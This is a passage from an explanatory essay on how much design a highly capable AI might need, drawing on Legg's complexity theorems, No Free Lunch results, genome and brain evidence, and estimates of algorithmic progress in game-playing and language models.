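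Guessing at random doesn't help much either. The opposing program can output whichever digit the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than a coin flip. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg uses it to show that no computable method can eventually predict every computable sequence.

### The theorem and its proof

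Legg's main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. The proof uses the predictor's opposing sequence. The predictor never learns this sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be greater than n. But the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least n minus a small constant.

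The theorem seems at first to support Tomasik's claim that a very capable system needs a very complex design. It applies even to the learning program itself, since a predictor whose program is too simple can still fail no matter how much of the sequence it sees.

However, the complexity the theorem requires can be almost entirely one number. Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough, and most of the length of the one he constructs is the count of programs up to n bits long that go on printing digits forever. With this count built in, the predictor can run all the programs side by side until that many have printed enough digits, and then ignore the rest. No general procedure can calculate the count, so engineers couldn't arrive at it by tuning parts, and there is no reason to think that human brains contain it.

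A predictor for every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would need only about 125 kilobytes, well under half the size of nanochat's code, but nobody could find the right 125 kilobytes.

### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg derives a similar result for predictors. Once n is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist.

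To see why, suppose somebody could prove this of some predictor for n equal to a million. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first suitable one and print the predictor it concerns. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. Because such a short program produces the predictor, the predictor would have low complexity. But by the main theorem its complexity must be about a million, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000.

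He concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. AI research has become mainly experimental, but probably not because of this theorem, since nobody needs a language model to learn every sequence of a given complexity. Engineers can build a good predictor without a proof, and mathematicians may still prove more modest things about it.

### Sequences that matter in practice

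To satisfy Legg's condition, a predictor has to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including the one constructed by running the predictor's own program and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Weather isn't produced this way. People sometimes act against a prediction, as when a trader who knows a rival's strategy bets against it, but to defeat a predictor at every step, an opponent needs a copy of its program and enough computing power to run it.

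A full superintelligence also only has to far exceed the best humans, which it could do without being a universal predictor. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, there are also sequences that people would fail to predict.

Legg proves that a simple predictor can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 counts as learning a sequence of a million coin flips followed by endless zeros, even though it learns nothing about the coin flips. A short program that looks for repetition is more useful. If the sequence is an encyclopedia printed over and over, the program will eventually predict every letter, although its designer put none of the text in.

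The sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth digit within 2^n steps. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the digits so far and predicts the next digit printed by the first one on its list. By the 300th digit, the limit of 2^n steps is about 10^90, far more than any computer could carry out. The short predictor can therefore learn practically any sequence that a real machine could generate.

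This predictor is much too slow to use, because by the 300th digit a single guess could take up to about 10^181 steps. A short design can be extremely powerful if time doesn't matter, so the dispute between Tomasik and his critics must be about designs that are fast enough to run.

Legg points out that his theorem also has versions in which computing time counts towards complexity. If a predictor takes a certain time over each guess, its opposing sequence takes only slightly longer to generate. But these versions again depend on a sequence constructed against the predictor, so they don't establish whether a fast predictor of ordinary events needs a long design.

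### Complexity from data and computation

A trained model can be no more complex than everything that went into its training, apart from a few bits of instructions. As a formula, this is:

K(trained model) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(random seed) + constant

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. The random seed is a short number from which a computer generates all the "random" choices it makes during training. The formula applies a general rule, given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. The rule holds because, if a program f turns x into something else, a description of f and x also describes the result.

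Kimi K3's download is about 12.5 trillion bits. A million lines of training code would supply at most about 320 million bits, and a random seed perhaps 64. If the training text consists of 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text about four characters long) and each compresses to three bits, the text could supply up to 60 trillion bits, nearly five times the size of the download. On these rough numbers, almost all the trained model's complexity could come from text that nobody wrote in order to design an AI system.

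This is only an upper limit. It doesn't show how much of the data's complexity ends up in the model, or whether that complexity is useful there.

The formula also omits running time. AlphaZero used no human data, so the rules of the game, the learning program and the random seed completely describe its weights. The formula therefore implies that the weights have very low complexity, yet they take up megabytes and contain knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy. Finzi and colleagues argue that it would be wrong to say AlphaZero had learned almost nothing, because turning the short description into the weights takes thousands of hours on specialised chips.

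Training a language model takes an estimated 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^24 operations, which would take a computer performing a trillion operations a second about 190,000 years. A complete description of the model might fit on a few hard drives, but anyone who had only the description would still have to do all that computation.

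AlphaZero therefore got its useful detail from computation, with almost none from its designers or from data. This supports the idea that a simple system can build a complex one, at least in fields like chess, where a program can generate its own experience and score the results.

Finzi and colleagues define a quantity called epiplexity to measure what a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. They consider all the programs that can predict the data within a given time. For each, they add the program's length to the number of bits needed to record whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives each side a probability of one half.

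They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation and extracted a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from its output.

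Even the order of the data can matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained some models on chess games recorded as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games recorded with the final position first, so that the models had to infer the moves from it. With enough computation, the second group predicted the games less accurately but learned more structure from them. Preparing data can therefore be design work, even if it adds no new information.

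### The No Free Lunch theorems

According to one of the No Free Lunch theorems, if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same average success on examples it hasn't seen. People often cite these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed algorithm. If so, a system that could do practically everything would need a great many designs, much as Hanson expects.

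Ten photographs are each labelled "cat" or "dog". A learner sees eight of the labels and has to guess the other two. If every labelling of the ten photographs is equally likely, so are the four possible pairs of missing labels. Whatever the learner guesses, it will get one of the two right on average, so an algorithm designed to learn well does no better than one designed to learn badly.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reply that the equal probabilities are unreasonable because they make the past useless as evidence. Even if the sky had been blue for a thousand years, it would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They instead assume that simpler problems are more probable, using Solomonoff's weights, and prove that some algorithms then do better than chance. They call this first result "extremely weak" because the advantage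 may be tiny.

Their second result is about a classifier that always picks the simplest rule consistent with its training examples. If those examples are a random sample and make up a small part of a large, simple collection, the error rate on the rest is at most roughly 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true rule and m is the number of training examples. For a rule of 500 bits and 100,000 examples, the error rate would be at most about 1%. No computer can run this classifier exactly either, because no program can always find the simplest rule.

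A preference for simplicity also can't make up for unrepresentative examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four binary digits, each labelled with its first digit. If a learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. A random sample would probably reveal the true rule. An AI system that has practised only on tasks a program can score may have a similar problem when judging a treaty.

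Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that real neural networks also prefer simplicity. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network performed well, even though the tables had none of the spatial patterns it was built to find. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights favoured repetitive sequences.

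If most problems people care about have simple structure and neural networks favour such structure, one learner may be enough for many of them. This is a good answer to the No Free Lunch theorems, but it doesn't refute Hanson's view, because a network that can predict airline delays may still be far from learning every cognitive task well. Goldblum and colleagues also accept that transformers use limited computation on each input and fail at some simple recursive problems. A rule that is easy to write as a program can therefore still be hard for a network to learn.

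Goldblum and colleagues also calculate how much data it takes to choose a design. A developer could test 100 million different models on 20,000 examples and be 99% sure that the winner's true error rate was within 3.4 percentage points of the measured one. A choice among 100 million options amounts to only 27 bits. But the developer would have to train all 100 million models first, which they agree is impractical. Choosing a design can therefore require a huge amount of work even when the choice takes very few bits to specify.

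### How far the ideal is a guide

Some researchers treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard that practical AI systems approach as they get more computing power. Sterkenburg doubts that this comparison is useful, partly because the choice of programming language can change an object's Kolmogorov complexity by as much as one likes. For example, Kimi K3's weights would count as extremely simple in a language designed so that a one-bit program prints all of them.

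This is less of a problem with ordinary programming languages, since a program that translates one into another is usually fairly short. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their own results to be about 100 to 500 bits. But Sterkenburg shows that any predictor a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal in some suitable language, so trying to get closer to the ideal gives a researcher very little guidance on what to build next.

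He also questions whether the method's success has anything to do with simplicity. Mathematicians can define the same predictors without mentioning short programs. The predictors' guarantee comes from giving some weight to every possibility in a very large class. No actual learner has this guarantee, because it has to leave out some computable possibilities. He thinks researchers should study what assumptions a learner makes and what kinds of data those assumptions suit. He considers neural networks' bias toward simple patterns a starting point for explaining why they work.

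Sterkenburg's criticism weakens the argument that AIXI's one-line equation implies a compact design engineers could use. It applies much less to the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, which concern real networks and real data. If he is right that every usable learner needs restrictive assumptions, then how much design a superintelligence requires depends partly on how many assumptions it takes to learn quickly in our world. None of these theorems shows whether those assumptions would fit into a few hundred lines of code or require millions.

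## What genomes and brains say about the size of the design

The human brain is the only known system that can learn to do practically everything people do. Its inherited design has to fit into a fertilised egg, mostly in the DNA, which gives some idea of how much design such a learner needs. If the inherited design is small, human-level AI may need far less design than the complexity of an adult brain suggests.

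### Counting the bits

Each base pair in DNA is one of four kinds, so it can carry two bits of information. In the appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen uses this to estimate how much genetic information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. The two species' genomes differ at about 125 million of their roughly 3 billion base pairs, which amounts to 250 million bits. Nobody knows what share of the differences affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits, which is about as much information as thirty copies of the King James Bible.

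He compares this with the wiring of an adult brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. Describing each connection coarsely, with ten numbers, would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times as much. Nielsen concludes that the genome can't list the connections and must contain only a broad architecture and some basic principles.

That conclusion would hold even if his assumptions changed a lot. The entire human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, while even one bit for each connection would take 100 trillion, about 17,000 times as many.

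The figure of 125 million bits is much less secure, mainly because it leaves out everything people share with chimpanzees. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought are in the part that differs, but he admits that the human brain might be only a minor upgrade on the chimpanzee's. If most of the important design is shared, the true figure could be many times higher, up to the 6 billion bits of the whole genome. He also counts the base pairs that differ but not the information needed to specify their positions. That would take roughly another 750 million bits if the differences were scattered at random, but far fewer if they occurred in long runs. The figure of 125 million bits could also be much too high, because many of the differences are probably chance mutations that do nothing.

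Neuroscientists call the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. The wiring an animal is born with has to come from rules short enough to fit in its DNA. Suppose neurons came in 3,000 types, and the genome encoded a table giving each ordered pair of types one of eight connection strengths. The table would have 9 million entries of three bits each, or 27 million bits. It would work for a brain of any size, because extra neurons of the same types need no new entries. But it wouldn't specify which of the millions of cells of the right type a neuron should connect to, so chance, learning or further rules would have to determine that.

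Such rules can produce complicated behaviour without learning, as when a foal stands within hours of birth. A designer could also use a short set of rules to specify a huge network, but we can't infer from this how hard it would be to find the right ones.

### Kurzweil's million lines of code

In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to estimate how much software it would take to simulate a brain. The biologist P. Z. Myers quotes the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* to attack it. Kurzweil starts with 800 million bytes for the genome and says that removing its repetition would compress it to 50 million. He assigns half of that to the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code. Without the compression, the same steps would give 16 million lines.

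Myers objects that the brain's design isn't in the genome. He describes the genome as a set of molecular tools, with rules for when cells use them. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he says Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. To understand what RHEB does, biologists had to run experiments on how it affects other proteins.

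Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design from the genome, and had meant only that the design is simpler than people think. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with one module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region involved in skills such as catching a ball. The NESS (2010) notes that both men think scientists have to examine the brain itself to reverse-engineer it.

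Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replies that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions add information. Similarly, we can't infer from the number of transistors in an Intel processor that all the games and office programs it runs are simple.

Myers is right that the genome doesn't limit the complexity of an adult brain. As with a trained model, the limit also depends on the other inputs, such as the contents of the egg, the child's experiences and chance events. But much of that extra complexity isn't design. Identical twins' brains differ in their detailed wiring and both work, so those details didn't have to be exactly right. The comparison with software is better for skills like arithmetic, which children learn from others but earlier generations had to invent.

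A more serious problem for Kurzweil is that a gene like RHEB can be short because chemistry carries out the steps the gene doesn't specify, and engineers have no way to replace that chemistry with a small amount of computation. The laws of physics take little space to write down, but simulating the growth of a brain from them would take an enormous amount of computation. AlphaZero's weights likewise had a short description but took a lot of computation to produce. The small genome is therefore evidence that a compact description of a human-level learner exists, but not that engineers can write a million-line version in any particular number of years.

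### Whether the brain gets harder to understand

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a separate argument against Kurzweil in 2011. They argued that understanding the brain gets harder as scientists learn more, because closer study reveals more variation among its neurons. They called this the "complexity brake" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that the software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Because of this difficulty, he thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 without a massive acceleration in science. Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had ignored the arguments in his 2005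 book.

Byrnes accepts much of Allen's pessimism about neuroscience but thinks it matters little for AI. One of his examples in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have mapped all its connections but, after decades of work, still can't fully explain how it functions. Yet it only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code.

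He gives a similar example from engineering, a circuit of 37 logic gates that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996 using artificial evolution. It worked, but it relied on quirks of the hardware and behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Evolution doesn't select for tidy mechanisms, so an evolved brain may contain a lot of complexity that a designer could leave out.

This is a good answer to Allen where engineers know what a part of the brain is for and can easily specify it, as they can with a rhythm. But nobody can yet specify what the brain does when it picks a promising research question. For abilities like that, engineers may still need the kind of understanding Allen had in mind, or a method that learns the ability without that understanding.

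### The rewired ferrets

If different parts of the brain learn in the same way, one fairly short set of rules could account for much of what people can do. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT. In newborn ferrets, the group removed the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

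Neurons in a normal visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and those that prefer the same angle sit together. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports a similar arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets. The neurons were as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly. The preferred angles are arranged around certain points like the blades of a pinwheel, and the rewired cortex had only about a quarter as many of these points per square millimetre. The connections within the cortex had also become more like those of visual cortex, although the researchers hadn't touched them. An earlier paper, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues), reports that rewired auditory cortex contained a map of the retina in place of its usual map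 of sound frequencies.

To test whether the animals could use this input, the group rewired only one side of the brain, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes. The ferrets learned to go left when the normal side received a light and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light even though the signal went to the auditory cortex.

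The ferrets' vision was crude, though. Telling a light from a sound takes very little sight. The ferrets could also tell some striped patterns apart, but they saw less fine detail than the normal pathway provides. Sur stressed the limits, telling MIT News that the environment does not "write on a blank slate" (*MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*).

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that people have read too much into such experiments. They accept that the rewired cortex helped the ferrets to see, because destroying it left them unable to detect the light, while damage to the ordinary visual pathway made little difference. But an animal can detect a light without neurons that respond most strongly to particular angles, so the test doesn't show that the auditory cortex acquired a new kind of computation. It may have applied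 an operation it could already perform to a new kind of signal.

This is a strong objection to the idea that any patch of cortex can take on any job, but a weaker one to the idea of a common learning method. Makin and Krakauer quote the original researchers' suggestion that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, which is roughly what a common method would predict. Still, the experiments compare only areas that process sight and sound, so they are weak evidence about language or planning.

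### How uniform the cortex is

The neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, looks similar from one region to another. Byrnes calls it "uniform-ish" and thinks a small column of cells does much the same calculation in a person as in a rat. He thinks human intelligence requires a great many columns, suitable connections between regions, and signals from elsewhere in the brain that direct attention to certain things, such as speech. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik attributes a similar idea to Jeff Hawkins and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suspect that the cortex runs one basic algorithm.

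Myers replies that repeated elements are not identical. Pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex, are easy to recognise, but each one is "as unique as a snowflake", and he says these differences matter. But they may not require separate design. Myers also says that the genome doesn't specify them, so they must come from development, experience or chance. An artificial network likewise repeats one kind of unit many times, and training gives each copy different weights.

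### Evidence for specialised parts

Other evidence supports Minsky's view that the mind has many different parts. Tomasik points out that even if the cortex uses one algorithm to classify its input, other brain structures do different work. The basal ganglia, for example, are involved in learning from rewards, and the amygdala in processing fear. He adds that nobody knows how many of these structures are essential to intelligence, or how easily engineers could replace them.

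Nielsen mentions complex behaviours found in every human culture, such as music and dance, the taboo on mother-son incest, and the use of verbs, pronouns and swear words. Many abilities also depend on particular brain areas, which are in similar places in everyone.

An ability can have a fixed location in the brain without having its own inherited design, so a fixed location is weaker evidence of such a design than it seems. An area's position may depend on where its inputs arrive. Reading, for example, is only a few thousand years old, too recent for people to have evolved a brain area specially for it, yet most readers recognise written words with roughly the same part of the brain.

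Experiments on damaged brains are more direct evidence of built-in structure. Makin and Krakauer describe one in which researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that served a single whisker. Neurons in the neighbouring patches did not switch to that whisker. The ones that already responded to it grew more responsive, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. Makin and Krakauer conclude that experience can strengthen abilities an area already has but can't give it new ones, even early in life.

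If a human brain starts with a map of the body, it isn't a blank network, but how much information its built-in structure takes is still an open question. A few rules can lay out such a map in advance, and the genome has room for only a limited number of rules.

### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes combines both kinds of evidence by dividing the brain into a part that learns and an innate part that steers it. The neocortex does much of the learning. It looks for patterns in what a person perceives, does and is rewarded for, builds a model that predicts what will happen, and uses it to choose actions that bring more reward. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie deeper and evolved earlier, contain instinctive responses to particular situations and do much of the steering.

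Byrnes expects the learning part to be far easier to understand, because each of its tricks must somehow lead to better predictions or better choices. An instinct needs no such general justification. Evolution could keep one that helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, and scientists would then have no simple explanation of what it is for. He even thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to work out than the nervous system of a worm with 100 neurons, since any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or a response to some rare event.

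If he is right, much of the brain's complexity is in parts an AI system doesn't need. He thinks builders could do without most human social instincts, although understanding those instincts would help people who want AI to share human values.

Learning and steering aren't entirely separate, because steering affects what a learner learns. A child who had no interest in voices might never pick up language. A reward for novelty was enough to get DeepMind's Atari player started on Montezuma's Revenge, but nobody knows how many such drives a learner would need to become good at negotiation or long-term research. If it needs hundreds, and each takes a lot of experimentation to get right, the steering part would still need much of Tomasik's detail.

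Byrnes has a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that the principles of the neocortex are already vaguely clear, and that this understanding could lead to human-level AI within a few decades. Many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries. He thinks both timelines could be right, because those neuroscientists are thinking of explaining every calculation the brain performs, while he is interested only in its learning method.

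### Evolution as a search

The genome can show roughly how long the inherited design is, but not how hard that design was to evolve. One way to judge the difficulty is by how often something similar has evolved. Salamon and colleagues note that complex learning evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses resembled a flatworm. Complex learning therefore seems to have been fairly easy to evolve once animals had simple nervous systems.

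The earlier steps are harder to judge because of a selection effect. Even if nervous systems evolved on only one in a billion planets with life, every creature able to wonder about this would live on one of those planets. The evolution of nervous systems on Earth is therefore little evidence that they evolve easily. Salamon and colleagues cite Hanson's suggestion that nervous systems may have needed a very unlikely coincidence.

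Octopuses and crows are better evidence because people would exist whether or not those animals were clever. But none of these animals has invented writing or science. Only our lineage has reached the human level, and we had to reach it to ask the question, so the selection effect still applies to that last step. The chimpanzee and human lines separated only about 5 million years ago, according to Nielsen, which suggests that the step was short, but it could still have been rare luck.

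Engineers may find the early steps easier than evolution did, since they start with working computers and learning programs rather than simple chemicals. Timelines depend on how much of evolution's search lies between those programs and human-level AI, and we can't tell that from the fossil record.

Salamon and colleagues also see evidence in the uneven quality of human abilities. People are superb at seeing and navigating, which their ancestors needed to do, but poor at long mental arithmetic. When they think about abstract subjects, they often use abilities that evolved earlier, for instance by picturing a relationship as a diagram. This suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones, and that enough specific abilities can add up to something close to general intelligence. On this view, evolution may have produced a general thinker without finding a compact principle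 of intelligence.

### Brain size and culture

The correlation between brain size and intelligence that Salamon and colleagues cite is loose, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. Body size and the number and arrangement of neurons also matter.

Tomasik cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who notes that the brains of human ancestors grew to about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's while keeping roughly the same structure. This growth was complete before language, cooking and farming appeared, so Tomasik attributes most of humanity's success to culture, which he calls "the new genome". If brain size alone explained that success, another fourfold increase might produce a superintelligence, and computer hardware is much easier to enlarge than a skull. Yudkowsky thinks the main difference between people and chimpanzees is probably in the brain's algorithms.

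These explanations are compatible. Chimpanzees who grow up among people don't learn mathematics, so the human brain must have something that lets it absorb culture. That something may be small even though the culture it absorbs is enormous.

AI systems get much of that culture from text. By the rough figures used earlier for Kimi K3, the training text could supply up to about 10,000 times as much information as the whole human genome, and engineers have to design almost none of that information.

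### From a human brain to a superintelligence

The brain is fairly good evidence that a learner of human ability doesn't need a design nearly as large as its finished wiring. Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code would make the design about as long as OpenAI's Codex CLI. Even if his estimate is sixteen times too low, large companies maintain programs of that size. Length alone is therefore unlikely to put human-level AI centuries away, and the time would go into working out what code to write. The point about length counts against Tomasik's comparison with Microsoft Office, which he uses to support a long timeline.

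An AI system might also need less design than a brain, because it doesn't have to control breathing, grow from a single cell or run on slow, unreliable neurons. But it might need more if the chemistry of development supplies useful structure that programmers would have to write themselves. The size of the genome therefore doesn't set a minimum or a maximum for the size of the code.

The evidence is thinner for full superintelligence, because no animal is superintelligent. If the same learning rules keep working in larger systems, a superintelligence may need little more design than a human-level AI. The human brain could grow only as large as mothers could give birth to and feed, while a data centre has no such limit. But that argument extends a trend beyond the largest case anyone has observed. Human brains also fall far short of superhuman ability at many tasks, and evolution never selected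 for solutions to whatever new problems appear beyond human level.

Culture can't fill this gap as easily, because a superintelligence would also need methods that nobody has found yet. Some might come from thinking faster or from combining what specialists know separately, but others could require slow experiments. Tomasik expects the step from human-level AI to a system much smarter than all of humanity to take years at least, and perhaps decades, because the improvement would be immense and hardware would limit it. Someone could therefore accept that estimate while rejecting his view that the design must be complex.

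## How many ideas AI progress has needed so far

The history of AI is more direct evidence than biology about how much design a capable system needs. If a few large insights produced most of the progress, the design still missing may be small too, whereas a history of thousands of small improvements would support Hanson's emphasis on detail. Researchers have looked for evidence in game-playing programs, the computing power that language models need, and a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI.

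### From Atari to MuZero

Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind built a series of programs that relied less and less on parts designed by hand:

| Program | What it did without | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Atari player (2015) | Knowledge of individual games | The score and a list of possible actions |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Hand-written rules for judging positions | Expert games to study, chosen features of the board, the rules, tree search |
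| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games and chosen features | The rules, the symmetry of the board, tree search |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The symmetry of the board and settings tuned for Go | The rules of Go, chess and shogi, tree search |
| MuZero (2019) | The rules when planning ahead, which it replaced with a model learned from play | The score, the moves allowed in the current position, tree search |

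Tree search means exploring possible continuations of a game before choosing a move. AlphaGo Zero also merged two of AlphaGo's networks, one for generating candidate moves and one for evaluating positions.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. DeepMind's program played better once its designers threw away all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He thinks Hanson's view implies that no single laboratory should have pulled so far ahead, because adapting AI to a new field should take components from many companies. Yet within two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than anyone. Yudkowsky had already made a similar point about the Atari player, writing that one big insight let DeepMind ignore what experts knew about dozens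 of games (quoted in Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay).

Tomasik replies that nobody had tried very hard to write programs for most of those games. The Atari player did worse than people at Ms. Pac-Man, and Microsoft researchers beat that game in 2017 by concentrating on it alone. Tomasik also treats the exploration reward that later let the player make progress on Montezuma's Revenge as an example of how AI usually advances by small tweaks. But the reward wasn't specific to one game, and the player had made no progress without it, so Yudkowsky could just as well call it an insight.

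Tomasik's main reply is that these worlds are simple. A Go program receives the whole board as input and can give a probability to every legal move, whereas in ordinary life the options are almost unlimited. He notes that there are more strings of fewer than 50 letters than atoms in the observable universe. Language models have since weakened this part of his reply. GPT-2 builds a text one piece at a time, choosing each from 50,257 possibilities, so it never has to consider the roughly 10^47 texts that ten pieces can form. His broader point about the simplicity of these worlds still holds, and Yudkowsky concedes that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI.

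In *How Different AGI Software*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a single innovation can sometimes make a big difference, but says such cases are rare. If so, one program that relies mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence about what a broad system needs. Christiano doubts that the jump was so large. In a written discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asks whether the introduction of neural networks even shows up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

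In any case, AlphaGo Zero relied on more than "one insight". It used tree search and a type of network from image recognition, both invented by other researchers. Still, the games show that a few general ideas can replace a lot of hand-built knowledge when a program can easily practise and check whether it has won.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Language models are a harder case, because they cover far more of what people do and nobody can simply list their parts. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 25 in a year, progress was fourfold.

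*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early study of algorithmic progress, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

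How much progress seems to come from algorithms depends on the choice of target. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, an old model can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes the newer algorithm look only slightly better. The old model might never reach a hard target at any affordable cost, and then algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

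Two estimates from December 2025 are higher and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 benchmarks into one capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assume that:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is a model's score, and F is the computation used to train it. The number k sets how much extra computation raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe gives an average k of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

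The estimated yearly gain depends on k, and only three families of models were available for estimating k. One family implies a fourfold gain per year and another a twentyfold gain. The full range of estimates is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation so far. The median of these lines gives 16-fold progress a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The post's estimate for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

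A trend line of this kind can rest on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that repeating this fivefold efficiency gain every month would produce a 244-million-fold gain in a year. Its best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

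Catching up can also be much easier than going first. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. But someone has to train the larger model first, so this kind of gain doesn't bring the next level of ability any closer.

We can't tell from the totals how many ideas produced them. Epoch AI finds a tenfold yearly gain hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have rather similar designs.

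### Where the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular ideas. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team ran ablations, in which they removed one component and measured how much more computation the system then needed to do equally well.

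On small models, most of the changes tested reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. Together, they reduced it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the kind of network common in language research before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

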